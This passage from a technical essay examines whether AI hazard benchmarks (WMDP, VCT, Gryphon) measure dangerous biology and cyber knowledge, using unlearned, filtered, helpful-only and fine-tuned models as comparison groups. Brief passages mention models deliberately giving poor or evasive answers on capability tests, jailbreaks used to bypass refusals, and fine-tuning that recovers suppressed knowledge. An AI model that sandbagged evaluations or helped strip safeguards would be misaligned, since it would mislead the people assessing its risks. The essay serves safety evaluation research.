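Li and colleagues settled on these two values by trial, 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for the larger Yi-34B. The model names give their sizes in billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Activations differ in scale between models, so the lower value for Yi-34B does not show that it had weaker protection.

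The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. For biology, the hazardous texts were the research papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, which makes this low group less independent of the test than it should be. The researchers also collected general biology papers to serve as the harmless texts, but used Wikipedia articles instead. They found that the method worked better when the two sets of texts had little in common, because similar texts partly retaught the model what it was supposed to lose. The retain loss therefore did little to protect harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject.

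### What the unlearned models lost

Li and colleagues tested both models on WMDP and MMLU, before and after unlearning. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects. Every question on both tests has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
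| WMDP-Cyber | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| WMDP-Chem (not unlearned) | 44.2% | 40.5% | 54.4% | 50.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| MMLU, college biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| MMLU, college computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
| MMLU, computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

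Comparing the two versions of Zephyr, unlike comparing virologists with novices, can show whether general knowledge of biology explains the gap in scores. The two versions score almost the same on college biology but differ by 36 points on WMDP-Bio. If WMDP-Bio measured general knowledge of biology, that gap should have been close to zero.

The virology row shows that unlearning reduced both models to about chance on MMLU's virology questions, which are introductory and harmless. The unlearned Zephyr lacks virology in general, so any virology test would separate it from the original, even one unrelated to weapons. This low group can help distinguish a virology test from a biology test, but not a test of dangerous virology from a test of ordinary virology, which is the distinction a developer would most like to make.

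The unlearned Yi-34B is a worse match for its original. It lost 6 points on college biology, 15 on computer science and 38 on computer security, and the last drop would leave it of little use to someone defending a network. An average over 57 subjects hides most of this damage, because a 38-point drop in one subject lowers an equally weighted average by less than one point.

How far the loss spreads seems to depend on the subject. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues removed physics, law and economics from Zephyr-7B. Removing physics hardly changed the score on the mathematics questions they wanted to keep (34.6% to 33.5%), but removing international and professional law lowered the score on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 32.4%. This is probably because law and jurisprudence share more vocabulary and ideas than physics and mathematics do. If so, removing hazardous virology would also damage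 knowledge of ordinary virology, because the two overlap in the same way.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering hazardous material out of the training data avoids the need to remove the knowledge later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters and the same architecture, changing only which documents each one saw. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the first 500 billion from web pages and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and question-and-answer examples.

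The filter had two parts, a keyword check and a classifier. For the keyword check, the researchers used another language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous-adjacent biology, and kept 6,178 of the terms. Any document with two or more of them failed the check. The classifier was a small language model that the researchers trained to tell these papers from other documents. It read only the documents that had failed the keyword check and could reinstate them.

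The strong filter used the keyword list alone. It removed 8.42% of documents from the first stage of training and 9.36% from the second. The weak filter was the same in the first stage, but in the second the classifier could restore documents the keyword list had flagged, so the filter removed only 4.96%. The filtered models were trained again on a small part of the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens, the same amount as the unfiltered model.

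| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 53% | 40% | 41% |
| WMDP-Bio, without questions that other models could guess from the options alone | 43% | 35% | 34% |
| WMDP-Bio, with the options not shown together | 36% | 24% | 27% |
| MMLU | 45% | 43% | 45% |
| Average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading | 56% | 56% | 58% |

The gap on the full WMDP-Bio is about 12 or 13 points, much smaller than the 36 points that unlearning produced in Zephyr-7B. This is partly because the unfiltered model's score was lower to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 72%. It is also partly because the filtered models could still use the wording of the options to guess answers. When the researchers scored each answer separately, the strongly filtered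 model's score fell to chance.

For benign biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. They show the results in a chart without numerical values, and their claim of no apparent net loss covers only abilities outside biology, although a filtered twin is most likely to differ from the original in unintended ways on benign biology. On a test set made up largely of biology documents, the keyword list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. Its terms included "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so a model trained without the flagged documents misses a good deal of ordinary medicine.

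Filtering may also have removed many exam-style documents because they contained biological terms. The filtered models would then have seen fewer multiple-choice questions, and might have scored lower because the format was less familiar. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by further training the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those with terms from the keyword list. On the harder-to-guess WMDP-Bio questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed near ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format is a poor explanation for it.

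Two models trained separately can also differ for reasons unrelated to the filter's purpose. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, the weakly filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 47%. Removing papers on viruses doesn't obviously explain this seven-point improvement, which may be a side effect of the changed mixture of documents or luck. That is a reason for caution about gaps of eight or nine points on WMDP-Bio. But O'Brien and colleagues trained four models with different combinations of the two filters, and all four scored between 34% and 37% on the harder-to-guess questions, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model. Luck is less likely to explain lower scores in all four.

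### Absent, suppressed and damaged knowledge

A low score on a hazard benchmark can have at least three causes. The knowledge may be absent, meaning the model has nothing stored from which it could work out the answer. It may be suppressed, meaning the model has stored it but something keeps it out of the answers. Or the model may have general damage, meaning it has become worse at reading questions, choosing between options or writing sentences, so it fails on hazardous topics along with everything else.

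General damage is the easiest to detect. Li and colleagues applied an older unlearning method called LLMU to Zephyr-7B. Its WMDP-Bio score fell from 65.5% to 59.5%, its MMLU score from 58.5% to 45.2%, and its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 7.33 to 1.00. Without the other two scores, the WMDP-Bio drop might look like a modest success. Almost any test, including one that only measured reading, would separate this model from the original, so the separation would give no support to a hazard benchmark.

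Suppression is harder to find because the model's general scores can look normal. It also changes what a gap between the twins' benchmark scores means. If a developer wants to know how much help users could get through a chat window that the developer controls, a low score is correct, because a model with well-suppressed knowledge gives less help. But if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the knowledge is still there and someone could change the weights to bring it back. A low score then underestimates what the released model could be made to do, so the gap between the twins is a fault in the test. Researchers who treated the suppressed model as a known low group would count that fault as evidence that the benchmark works.

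Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge with linear probes, simple statistical models that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which the researchers took as a sign that CUT had done more than mask the knowledge. But they also reported that further training could restore an unlearned model's score on WMDP-Cyber. A linear probe finds only information encoded in a simple way, so knowledge may remain in a model even when a probe fails to find it.

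The restored score is ambiguous too, because the further training used text about cybersecurity. The model might have recovered knowledge it already had, or learned the subject again from the new text.

### What unrelated training can reveal

Further training on an unrelated subject removes most of this ambiguity, because a model cannot learn virology from text that contains none. If its score on virology questions rises anyway, and its general scores do not, the model probably already had the knowledge before this training.

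O'Brien and colleagues ran this comparison with their filtered models and with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers apply after ordinary training. Like CUT, circuit breaking has a two-part objective, which leaves activations on harmless text alone and turns activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. Before any further training, circuit breaking lowered scores on the harder-to-guess WMDP-Bio questions slightly more than filtering did. Someone choosing a low group by its score would therefore have preferred the model with circuit breaking.

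Further training on general text unrelated to biology did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous-adjacent biology, but it quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking. The most natural explanation is that the filtered models had never learned most of the material, whereas circuit breaking had suppressed knowledge that the model still had.

If a model's score rises after further training, that is good evidence that the knowledge was suppressed. A score that stays low is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, because another kind of training might have brought it back. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this limit for all their attempts to improve the models' performance.

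A rise in score is not conclusive either. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues filled biology papers with errors and trained filtered models on them, hoping to make the models more confused about the subject. Scores on hazardous-adjacent questions often went up. The researchers suspect that the papers gave the models a general sense of the subject, which helped them guess. Text from an unrelated field is less likely to do this, but it might still make a model better at multiple-choice questions in general. Evaluators can check by giving the same training to a model that lacks the knowledge by design. If its score rises as much, they should not attribute the first model's rise to hidden knowledge.

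An open-book test gives a second way to tell the states apart. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still read and reason about a technical passage even though they had not learned the material. Models with circuit breaking tended to fail even when the abstract contained the answer, which suggests that the safeguard interferes with any handling of the topic.

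| State | General tests | Hazard questions after unrelated training | Hazard questions with the answer in a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent knowledge | Normal | Still low | High |
| Suppressed knowledge | Normal | Often higher | Often low |
| General damage | Low | Higher only if general scores recover too | Low |

A real model can be a mixture of the cases in the table. The keyword list missed about 2% of the relevant documents in the researchers' test set, so a filtered model has probably learned something about the subject. The unlearned Yi-34B shows signs of both suppression and damage. The table is therefore most useful for ruling out a pure case. A model that does well on general tests and open-book questions, and still scores low on the hazard benchmark after unrelated training, is a much better low group than a model known only to have a low score.

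The open-book result also shows that a filtered model is a low group that lacks facts but can still use them when they are provided. If it scores as high as its unfiltered counterpart on a benchmark, the questions may depend mainly on reasoning, or supply enough information to replace the missing facts. That would be a fault in a test of specialist knowledge, but not necessarily in a test of troubleshooting. A filtered model that can search the web may be nearly as helpful as an unfiltered one, so its low score describes the model without web search.

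### Removing smaller pieces of text

Filters that discard whole documents can remove an entire article on farming because of one paragraph on an infection, and they can miss a hazardous sentence in a document about something else. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring field to preserve. They used a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

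A classifier marked each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it, because a word like "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford tested how well each model predicted the words of medical articles, then calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens was equivalent to cutting the computing power devoted to medicine by a factor of more than 7,000. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30. Both effects grew with model size.

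This measure is useful for a known-groups check because it does not depend on any benchmark question. Researchers could use a model's predictions of ordinary text to confirm that it is weak in a subject before giving it the test they want to validate. Rathi and Radford note that the measure is somewhat biased in favour of filtering, because their method interferes directly with the model's training in predicting medical words, so they also used exams. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, but showed no noticeable loss in the humanities or in science outside biology and medicine.

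In free-form answers, the filtered models still produced medical words but mostly misused them. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Simple probes could separate medical from non-medical text in these models almost as well as in the unfiltered model, but they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models could apparently recognise medicine as a subject but had little knowledge of it, roughly like a human novice.

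Rathi and Radford cite *Deep Ignorance* and 2025 work by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as evidence that filtering documents with good classifiers can keep a model from acquiring chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. Token filtering could remove less of the surrounding science, which would make the filtered model a closer match to its unfiltered counterpart in everything except hazardous knowledge.

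### Keeping knowledge in one place

Every filter depends on labels, so the model still learns from hazardous documents mislabelled as safe. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model robust to such errors. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.

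1. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to the subject, only the reserved part can change.
2. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the researchers switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. When the label is uncertain, the whole network trains as usual.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved part to zero.

Mislabelled text does less harm with masking than with filtering, because the part of the model reserved for the subject already responds to that subject and tends to absorb more of the learning. In a small experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish while leaving some of it unlabelled. The filtered model quickly learned Spanish from the unlabelled stories. The model trained with masking learned less of it, although its English was somewhat worse.

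They also trained a model with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Masking gave a better trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Masking needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

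A model can appear to have lost its knowledge of a subject because it assigns very low probabilities to the relevant words, even if it still ranks the right one above the others. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in the Spanish experiment before comparing models. For biology, they checked that the model had become worse at predicting words in general, and that a few extreme failures did not account for the average decline.

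They then measured how much further training on biology each model needed to return to the level of an ordinary one:

| Method | Further training needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million tokens |
| Filter for biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter for biology and neighbouring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

This training uses the removed subject, so every model will eventually learn it, and only the speed is informative. A model with suppressed knowledge should recover it faster than another model could learn it from the beginning. The medical experiments are also consistent with RMU suppressing knowledge. Rathi and Radford found that their largest unlearned model started worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models but improved almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. The unlearned model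 needed about one-thirteenth as much medical text as the model that had never seen medical tokens.

Masking also lets one training run supply both models for a known-groups check, because the model should still have the unwanted knowledge until the researchers set the reserved part of the network to zero. Differences like the seven points on LAMBADA could then no longer come from chance variation between separate runs. The researchers would still have to check that zeroing part of the network had not caused general damage.

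Neither token filtering nor masking has yet produced an obvious low group for a hazard benchmark, because the experiments removed medicine, Spanish and encyclopaedia biology from fairly small models. Rathi and Radford could use exam questions only with their 1.8-billion-parameter models, because even unfiltered smaller models scored too low to show an effect. Virology troubleshooting is harder than most medical exams, so a filtered model and its unfiltered twin would probably have to be much larger. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing for their training runs at 6.9 billion parameters, and the developer of a leading model would have to repeat a far more expensive run to get a filtered twin. Masking could avoid the second run, but the developer would have to decide before training which knowledge to isolate.

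## Models without refusals or with extra training in the hazardous field

Filtering and unlearning produce models that should score lower than their counterparts. Developers also make models that should score higher, either by removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests (a helpful-only model) or by training it further on material from the hazardous field (a domain-fine-tuned model). A helpful-only model should have the same knowledge as the released version and differ only in refusing less often, whereas a domain-fine-tuned model is supposed to have more knowledge or skill. Researchers sometimes make both changes to one model, and then a higher score could come from either change.

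### What removing refusals tests

If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses 40% of a benchmark's questions and gets half of the rest right scores 30%. A helpful-only version with the same knowledge would score 50%. The two models are equally capable, but the 20-point gap could be mistaken for a successful known-groups check.

A benchmark meant to measure capability should give a model similar scores with and without its refusals, so a gap is evidence against the benchmark, or at least against its scoring. The gap is correct if a developer wants to know how much help people would get from the released model, because refusals affect that help.

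Leaving refusals out of the calculation only partly solves the problem, because the refused questions may be easier or harder than the rest. In another invented case, a released model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 60 right, or 40%. The helpful-only version answers all 100 and gets 45 right. It seems to be five points better, but it may have got the same 24 right among those 60 questions. Its lead would then come entirely from the 40 refused questions, which were easier (21 right, or 53%). Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing the two models only on questions that both answered.

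### Refusals in Beam's scores

Reflection AI counted refusals separately from errors on WCB. It put the 96 questions to Beam three times, and a language model judged which of the 288 responses were refusals. Beam answered 37.9% correctly and refused 4.9%. Excluding the refusals raised its accuracy to 39.8%, enough to move it from eighth to sixth among 13 models.

These percentages correspond to 109 correct answers and 14 refusals. If Beam had answered those 14 as well, it would have scored between 37.9% (all wrong) and 42.7% (all right). The 39.8% figure is based on the assumption that the refused questions were about as hard for Beam as the others. Reflection AI warns that accuracy without refusals may cover different questions for different models, which is a good reason not to give the change in rank much weight.

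Reflection AI did not separate refusals from errors on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT. Beam's 52% on the VCT could therefore include a refusal rate anywhere from zero to 48%, so the score can't be used to estimate how a helpful-only version would have done. Beam's refusal rate on WCB is a poor guide to its rate on these tests, because its refusals did not match how dangerous the task appeared. It refused some of WCB's research problems but did not refuse in any of its completed attempts at an ABC-Bench task on getting DNA orders past safety screening. On a task about designing DNA fragments, it refused once in 28 completed attempts. Excluding that attempt would raise its success rate from 82.1% (23 of 28) to 85.2% (23 of 27).

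The count also depends on what qualifies as a refusal. For WCB, Reflection AI counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. But its safety training had rewarded Beam for either refusing harmful requests or "pivoting" away from them, and an answer that changes the subject would count as an error.

A model could also give a deliberately poor answer. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a check for this. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of several versions of Claude Opus 4.6, including a helpful-only one, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness. This can catch evasive answers that a refusal count would miss, although the grader may not reliably distinguish deliberate errors from accidental ones.

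### Helpful-only models in safety assessments

Developers use helpful-only models mainly to stop refusals from hiding a capability. Anthropic did so for the September 2026 system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Refusals had lowered performance in experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, in uplift trials, and in automated tests related to known biological weapons, including the VCT. Several of the scores for these assessments therefore come from a helpful-only version. For automated tests related to novel weapons, Anthropic used the final version of Mythos 5.1.

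Anthropic's helpful-only version came from an earlier point in training than the final model, so it could differ in knowledge as well as in its tendency to refuse. It still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Expert testers also found that the model gave over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as real figures, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. A helpful-only score can therefore underestimate the final model's knowledge.

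Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign by itself. The released version refused, while the helpful-only version fell well below the capability needed. Developers need this comparison because a refusal alone doesn't show whether a model can run such a campaign.

In biology, the clearest pair of results comes from OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed its refusals and added biology material, its score passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Because the zero came from refusals, the gap of more than 20 points is almost no evidence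 about whether the test measures biological knowledge.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) helps interpret other low scores by separating failures caused by refusal from the rest. OpenAI did this after outside reviewers commented on the methods. It also confirmed that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, which asks for the error in a laboratory procedure, so removing refusals could not raise that score.

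Developers sometimes have no helpful-only version of a competitor's model. When other companies' models refused the Gryphon questions, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks make the comparison less equal because they may interfere with a model's answers or fail on some questions. If refusals are very rare, developers can test the released version instead. Wallace and colleagues did this for OpenAI's o3 on the cybersecurity tests, where it refused only 0.7% of the time.

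### Extra training in biology: the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues trained one copy of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology, and another in cybersecurity, to estimate what someone who downloads gpt-oss could make it do. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They wanted to inform OpenAI's decision on releasing the model, so, as in most work on unlearning, they used the benchmarks to judge the model rather than using the model to judge the benchmarks.

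They compared the biology model with three other downloadable models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and with a helpful-only version of o3. The table compares the results of OpenAI's own biology tests with the performance of human experts.

| Test | What it asks for | Expert score | gpt-oss after biology training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
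| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Choices that depend on knowledge people rarely write down | 63% at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory procedures | Median 42% | Below the median |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% at the 80th percentile | Below the 80th percentile |

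The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On SecureBio's VCT, HPCT, MBCT and WCB, it did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the most capable of the downloadable models, but on Gryphon Free Response the other three were all within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues did not give the other three the same biology training, so they acknowledge that the comparison underestimates what those models could do.

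These results show that a model trained in biology is not necessarily an expert in biology. A well-funded effort produced a model that roughly matched an existing general-purpose model and stayed below the experts at finding faults in procedures, even though OpenAI had added training material aimed at that weakness. A researcher who assumed that the model could serve as a high group in laboratory troubleshooting would have been wrong, or at least would have had little evidence for the assumption.

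Wallace and colleagues also attribute most of the biology model's improvement to removing refusals and to the web-browsing tool. If the trained model can browse and the original cannot, their scores on a knowledge test may differ even though both have the same biology knowledge in their weights. Researchers should give the tool to both models or to neither.

Separating these causes requires testing at least three versions of the model with the same tools: the released version, a helpful-only version, and a helpful-only version with the additional biology training. If, for example, they scored 20%, 45% and 50%, removing refusals would account for 25 points of the 30-point gain and biology training for 5. Someone who tested only the first and third versions would probably attribute the entire gain to biology training.

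### Extra viral data: the genome-model study

The same contrast is possible with genome models, which learn from DNA sequences by predicting the next letter. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to reduce the risk of misuse. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested a version with 7 billion parameters before and after training it on sequences from such viruses.

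One of their tests compares the model with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viral proteins, using 156,178 mutated sequences from 16 datasets. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the mutations by how probable the model found them and calculated the rank correlation with the measured effects. They ignored the sign, so 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The average correlation was 0.034 before the extra training and 0.164 afterwards.

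The later score is nearly five times the earlier one and close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not left out such viruses. But it is still low. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the ranking explained about 0.1% of the variation before and about 2.7% after. Wei and colleagues call the correlation modest and do not think the model's abilities are easy to exploit. The two versions can serve as low and high groups only relative to each other.

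It is also unclear how much the model learned from the extra viral training. Wei and colleagues trained linear probes on Evo 2's internal activations, using a small sample of the measured mutations, and tested them on the rest. Before the extra training, the best probe reached a correlation of 0.159, almost the same as the model's own predictions after it. The training hardly improved the probe's result. Evo 2 may already have picked up some relevant information from the genomes its developers left in its training data, and the extra training may mainly have made its predictions reflect that information.

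The probe results also call for some caution, because the probes were trained on measured answers. As a control, the researchers trained similar probes on a Llama language model that had not been trained on DNA. Evo 2's probe reached a correlation of 0.159, 52.8% better than Llama's, which implies about 0.10 for Llama. A probe can therefore achieve much of that correlation without a genome model. The rest is evidence that Evo 2 held some information its ordinary predictions did not show, though the two models differ in too many ways for the gap to measure that information exactly.

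Wei and colleagues also tested how much the extra training improved the model's predictions of genomes from viruses left out of that training. When they left out one species but trained on others in its genus, the model soon predicted the missing species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from the original training data. When they left out a whole genus and trained on the rest of the family, predictions improved much less. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a sequence, fell by about 20% for one papillomavirus genus but stayed above the level for harmless DNA. For a herpesvirus genus, perplexity did not fall significantly.

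The trained model therefore belongs in the group expected to score high for close relatives of the viruses it trained on, but perhaps not for other viruses. If a benchmark covers many viral families, equal scores before and after training might be the correct result.

The language models in *Deep Ignorance* were harder to change. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the models were still substantially resistant to this training. The two studies differ in model, data and measure, so they are not directly comparable, but together they show that the effect of extra training has to be measured in each case.

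### How extra training can go wrong

A domain-fine-tuned model can fail to be a high group for at least three reasons.

- It may have learned the format. A model that practises on thousands of select-all questions may get better at deciding how many statements to tick, and exact-match scoring would reward this even if it had learned no virology.
- It may not have gained the skill. The material may repeat what the model knows, or teach facts when the test requires diagnosis.
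- It may have lost other abilities. Narrow training can make a model worse at following instructions or at reasoning through an unfamiliar problem, and this can cancel out what it gained.

The third fault can hide a real improvement. In an invented test with 50 factual and 50 reasoning questions, a model might go from 20 to 28 correct on the factual questions and from 25 to 17 on the reasoning questions. Its total would stay at 45 out of 100 even though its knowledge had improved.

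To help separate gains in virology from practice with the question format, researchers could train one copy of a model on virology and a control copy on another subject, for example soil science, with the same number of questions in the same format. If the original model scores 40% on the virology benchmark, the soil-science copy 50% and the virology copy 55%, ten of the virology copy's 15 extra points probably come from practice with the format or from further training in general. Only the remaining five are good evidence of a gain in virology.

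As with unlearned models, researchers also need evidence of the change from outside the benchmark. A good check has new questions, a different format and the same underlying skill. For a select-all troubleshooting test, the trained model might explain in writing what went wrong in unpublished experiments, while virologists grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers should run this check first, and include a general test to look for damage. (Questions that appeared in the training material cannot serve for either purpose.)

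TroubleshootingBench comes close to this kind of check. OpenAI added it after outside reviewers, including SecureBio, examined the fine-tuning method. PhD scientists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories, changed several steps if the procedure came from a publication, and then introduced realistic errors. The final set has 52 procedures with three questions each, and 12 other PhD scientists provided the human baseline. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the rival downloadable models, both with and without the extra biology training. The lead therefore existed before that training and does not show that the training worked.

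The check must also measure something close to the skill being tested. In the genome study, Wei and colleagues trained the model on more influenza sequences, and it became much better at predicting them. They then used probes to predict how lethal different influenza strains are in mice. The best correlation was 0.46 before the extra training and only about 5% higher after it. If they had taken better sequence prediction as proof of a stronger model, they would have expected the correlation to rise sharply and might have blamed the test when it did not.

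### When the scores do not rise

A null result, in which extra training leaves the benchmark score unchanged, means different things depending on that independent check.

| Independent check | Hazard benchmark | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The benchmark responds to the skill |
| Rises | No change | The benchmark misses the skill, or lost abilities cancel the gain |
| No change | Rises | The model learned the format or the answers |
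| No change | No change | The training probably failed, so the benchmark remains untested |

Invented figures can illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose researchers are 50% confident that a benchmark is valid. A valid benchmark would show a rise 90% of the time if the skill improved and 10% of the time if it did not, while an invalid one would show a rise 10% of the time either way. If an independent check makes the researchers 95% sure that the training worked, a valid benchmark has a 14% chance of showing no rise (1 − 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × 0.1), compared with 90% for an invalid one. The likelihood ratio is 0.14 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.16, so a null result lowers their confidence in the benchmark to about 13%. If they are only 30% sure that the training worked, a valid benchmark has a 66% chance of showing no rise, and a null result lowers their confidence only to about 42%.

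In the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study, extra training had little measurable effect. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles and held back professional-level ones for the test. The trained model scored slightly higher on the test puzzles, but within the confidence interval of the original model's score. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain several steps together, every version scored zero without hints.

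This result does not show that the puzzles fail to measure hacking skill. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals made no difference. The trained model did not try browsing on 74% of attempts and found useful information that way on only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on a few hundred puzzles changed little, since the model had already had extensive training in working through long tasks. The training set also covered cryptography well but had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws.

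The training probably did not produce a much better hacker, so the result neither supports nor undermines the benchmark. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, and neither method gained more than four percentage points. This makes it less likely that the model had a large ability they failed to bring out, though a more elaborate set of tools might still have revealed one.

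Wallace and colleagues found another null result when they compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's original training but not in o4-mini's, so the researchers expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests. They used the same training data to remove both models' refusals, and the two models then did about equally well on both general and biology tests.

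One explanation is that the biology tests depend more on general ability than on specialised knowledge. Another is that halving the material removed few facts, because the remaining half repeated most of them. A third is that gpt-oss had an advantage unrelated to the biology data that made up for the missing material. Directly measuring how well each model knew the contents of the reduced datasets would help to choose between these explanations. If o4-mini knew them much better and still scored no higher, the validity of the tests would be in doubt.

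## Older against newer models: hazard knowledge or general ability

When gpt-oss and o4-mini did equally well on biology tests despite their different training data, one explanation was that the tests depend mostly on general ability. General ability could also explain the results of the easiest known-groups check, which compares older models with newer ones. This check doesn't require virologists or a matching model trained on filtered data, because developers already run the same benchmarks on each new model. If newer models know more about dangerous biology, a valid hazard benchmark should give them higher scores.

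Newer models usually score higher than older ones on hazard benchmarks, but they also improve on almost every other test, so the gains may reflect general ability rather than hazard knowledge. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released from November 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks and found large gains. A forum post with the same title names three of the eight on which top scores had become almost too high to show further progress. WMDP-Bio tests hazard knowledge, but the other two, MMLU's biology questions and PubMedQA, cover general biology and ordinary medical research.

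A history quiz would probably rank the 27 models in much the same order. Suppose a newer model outscores an older one 95% of the time if a test measures hazardous knowledge, and 93% of the time if it measures only general ability. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.93, or about 1.02, so a higher score for the newer model is almost no evidence that the test measures hazardous knowledge.

### Separating out general capability

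Researchers can learn more from the same scores by treating each one as a sum:

score = a + b × general capability + c × hazard-specific capability + error.

Here a is a constant, b is the number of points a model gains per unit of general capability if its hazard-specific capability stays the same, and c is the number it gains per unit of hazard-specific capability if its general capability stays the same. The error term covers luck and the quirks of particular questions. For a history quiz, c is zero. A hazard benchmark needs a positive c, but rising scores across generations cannot show that it has one, because a positive b would produce them even if c were zero.

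Nobody can observe hazard-specific capability directly, so researchers estimate what general capability leaves unexplained.

1. Give each model a general-capability score based on tests unrelated to the hazard.
2. Find the straight line that best predicts the models' hazard scores from their general-capability scores.
3. Subtract each model's predicted hazard score from its actual one. The difference is the remainder.

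The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and can supply the score for the first step. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. A straight line works best for middling scores because scores bunch together near chance and near the maximum.

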